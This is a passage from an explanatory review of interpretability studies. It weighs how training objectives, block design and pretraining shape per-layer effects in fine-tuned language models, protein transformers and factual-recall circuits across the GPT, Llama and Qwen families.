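Fine-tuning can still change a model's representations by different amounts at different depths. *Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning* (Billa, 2026) measured these changes in 240 runs of 15 models. At seven relative depths in each run, it rotated the model's vectors from before and after fine-tuning into the best alignment and measured how much they differed. It then fitted a line to the seven values. A positive slope means that fine-tuning changed the vectors more near the output.

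The slope was positive in 189 of 190 runs with standard training. One reason could be that later layers receive larger updates, because they are closer to the loss. Billa therefore rescaled the updates so that every layer's weights changed by the same proportion at each step:

```
size of update(l) / size of weights(l) = 0.001      for every layer l
```

With equal updates, the result depended on both the objective and the design of the block, which can run attention and the MLP in sequence or in parallel. Some objectives asked the model to predict tokens. Others were contrastive, which here means that the model learned to give two versions of the same text similar vectors. Averaging Billa's slopes for four small decoder models gives:

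| Block design | Token prediction | Contrastive objectives |
|---|---|---|
| Sequential (OPT-125M and GPT-2 medium) | 0.47 | 0.12 |
| Parallel (Pythia-160M and CodeGen-350M) | 0.09 | −0.16 |

Switching from token prediction to contrastive training lowers the average slope by 0.35 in the sequential models and 0.25 in the parallel ones. The difference between the two block designs is 0.39 with token prediction and 0.29 with contrastive training. In this sample, the training objective and the block design have effects of similar size, and their interaction is small.

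The comparison between objectives is better controlled than the one between block designs, because each model was fine-tuned on every objective. The models with different block designs also differ in their original training data, number of layers and other details. Billa acknowledges that a causal claim about block design would need models that differ only in that.

The results for larger models make the block design look less important. For ordinary next-token prediction, the slope was 0.30 in OPT-125M and zero in Pythia-160M. At 1.3 to 1.4 billion parameters, it was 0.10 in OPT and 0.27 in Pythia. Billa says the difference narrowed, but the order of the two models also reversed. Parallel blocks evidently don't prevent the slope from forming.

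The low slopes for contrastive objectives may partly come from the control, which scales updates to a standard size. These objectives produce almost no gradient in the early layers of decoder models, so enlarging the updates there mostly amplifies noise, which changes the early layers and flattens the slope.

Billa's measure also differs from an influence profile because the vectors at a late layer contain the accumulated changes from all earlier layers. A positive slope therefore doesn't mean that the late layers themselves changed the most, or that skipping them would do more damage. The experiment is better evidence that architecture and objective can jointly affect how learning spreads through the layers than that they jointly determine what each layer does.

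### Protein models with different objectives

Comparing protein models seems at first to isolate the effect of the training objective. *From Words to Amino Acids* compares seven families of protein transformers. ProGen2 and ProGen3 predict the next amino acid from left to right. The other five families fill in masked amino acids or learn to restore corrupted sequences (diffusion). Only these five families have regions of weak effects in both the early and late layers.

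However, the model families differ in more than their objective. Models that fill in masked amino acids can attend in both directions, while left-to-right models can attend only backwards. ProGen3 uses mixtures of experts, Profluent-E1 also reads related protein sequences, and ESM3 can take a protein's structure as input. Their training data also differs. The paper explicitly leaves comparisons between families outside its scope.

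The skipping test also differed, because the researchers could measure effects on later positions only in the left-to-right models. For the others, they masked 15 per cent of the amino acids in each sequence, skipped the layer at a random selection of positions and measured the effect on the remaining masked positions. The model could then use unaltered positions on both sides, which might make skipping an early layer look less harmful.

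Comparing ESM2 with DPLM is more informative about the objective, because both models attend in both directions and learned from the same protein database, UniRef50. ESM2 learned to fill in masked amino acids, while DPLM learned through diffusion. Both have the two regions of weak effects, so this change of objective didn't remove either one. The change is fairly small, though, because both objectives train the model to recover missing parts of a sequence from the surrounding context.

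ESM3 and DPLM2 also help in judging the effect of adding protein structure. ESM3's strongest layers are in the middle and later parts of the network. The vectors for a protein's sequence and its structure are very similar in the first 60 per cent of ESM3's layers, then diverge. The researchers suggest that ESM3 uses its early layers to align the two kinds of input, which would leave most other processing to later layers.

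But DPLM2 was also trained on both sequences and structures, and its early and middle layers still have the strongest effects, so training on structure is evidently not enough to produce ESM3's profile. Unlike ESM3, DPLM2 started from the weights of a DPLM model trained only on sequences. It also uses a shared tokenizer and output for both kinds of data, whereas ESM3 keeps them separate. Either difference may explain why the profiles differ.

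### Factual recall in different model families

Comparisons between language model families have the same problem. In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) examined how 17 models from the GPT, Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families recall facts. Earlier work on GPT models had traced factual recall mainly to early MLPs. Choe and colleagues found the same pattern in most GPT and Llama models, but in Qwen the early attention sublayers also seemed important. They attribute the difference to architecture.

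The first test was causal tracing, which restored the output of one sublayer at the subject's last token. In GPT-2 XL and Llama 3.2 1B, restoring early MLPs did the most to recover the right answer. In Qwen 2.5 1.5B, restoring early attention had a large effect, mostly in the fourth layer.

The second test, severing, seemed to contradict the first. Choe and colleagues again restored part of the residual stream, but held either the attention or the MLP output at its corrupted value. The table gives the resulting drop in the restoration effect when they severed the layers where it was most concentrated:

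| Model | Attention severed | MLP severed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 31% | 70% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 11% | 89% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 8% | 84% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 0% | 84% |

By this measure, MLPs are more important in every model, and Qwen looks much like Llama. Choe and colleagues conclude that severing does not fully suppress attention, because information can take other routes through the model.

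The two tests can also disagree because they measure different things. Suppose an MLP writes the right answer whenever its input contains at least one unit of information about the subject. In the corrupted run, its input contains none. Restoring the attention output adds one unit, so the MLP writes the answer, and the full effect is attributed to attention.

In the severing test, the restored stream already contains that unit, so holding attention at its corrupted value makes no difference. Holding the MLP at its corrupted value removes the answer completely. Restoration shows that attention can supply the missing information, and severing shows that the model doesn't need attention to supply it again. Both results can hold, because Qwen's early attention could deliver information that its MLPs then use to recall the fact.

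Choe and colleagues preferred a third test. They set the attention or MLP output to zero at the subject's last token in five consecutive layers, then counted how many of the model's 50 most likely tokens were related to the subject. Blocking attention in early layers sharply reduced this count in Qwen but not in GPT-2 XL or Llama 3.2 1B. Five layers make up 10 per cent of GPT-2 XL, 18 per cent of the Qwen model and 31 per cent of the Llama model, so the intervention wasn't equally severe. That difference can't explain why Qwen was more sensitive than Llama, however, because a larger share of Llama's layers was blocked.

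The difference between Qwen and Llama therefore seems real for these two models, but it doesn't show that architecture is the cause. Their blocks have nearly the same design, but their training data, tokenizers and training recipes differ. GPT-2's older design differs more from Llama's than Qwen's does, yet GPT-2 resembles Llama in this test. If block design were the main cause, we would expect Llama's results to be closer to Qwen's than to GPT-2's.

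Some models also depart from their family's pattern. Early attention contributed strongly in GPT-2 Large when Choe and colleagues restored it. Llama 3.2 3B was sensitive to blocking early attention, while Llama 3.1 8B was mainly sensitive to blocking early MLPs. Because models in one family can differ in width, depth and training, these exceptions don't identify a cause either, but they show that family alone doesn't determine the pattern.

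The DeepSeek models, which are further-trained versions of Qwen and Llama, generally kept the recall pattern of the model they started from. Similar further training did not make the Qwen and Llama versions alike. This suggests that the pattern was already in place after pretraining. But each architecture was pretrained with its own data and recipe, so this comparison can't separate the effect of the architecture from that of pretraining.

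Choe and colleagues acknowledge that the causes remain unclear, and suggest tokenization and architectural details as possibilities. To separate the two effects, someone would have to train the Qwen and Llama designs on the same text with the same tokenizer.

### How far each factor moves the profile

Of the changes to training, growth has the best-documented effect. In the 1.7-billion-parameter model trained with growth, provisional predictions kept improving until layer 24 instead of layer 18, a difference of a quarter of the stack, and the middle layers showed a new repeating pattern. Training therefore had a large effect on the middle and end of the profile but did not change its most familiar feature, the high sensitivity of the earliest layers.

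Switching from pre-norm to post-norm may have a larger effect than any training change has produced, because it seems to reverse which end of the stack a model can do without. However, the evidence comes from two small models. Architectural changes in larger models had smaller effects, and LayerNorm Scaling shifted influence in the wrong direction.

These sizes are not strictly comparable because the experiments used different measures and models. It would help to grow a post-norm model and compare it with a conventionally trained post-norm model and a grown pre-norm one. If growth strengthened the late layers only in the pre-norm model, its effect would depend on the architecture. If it strengthened them in both grown models, training would have a more general influence on how much each layer contributes.
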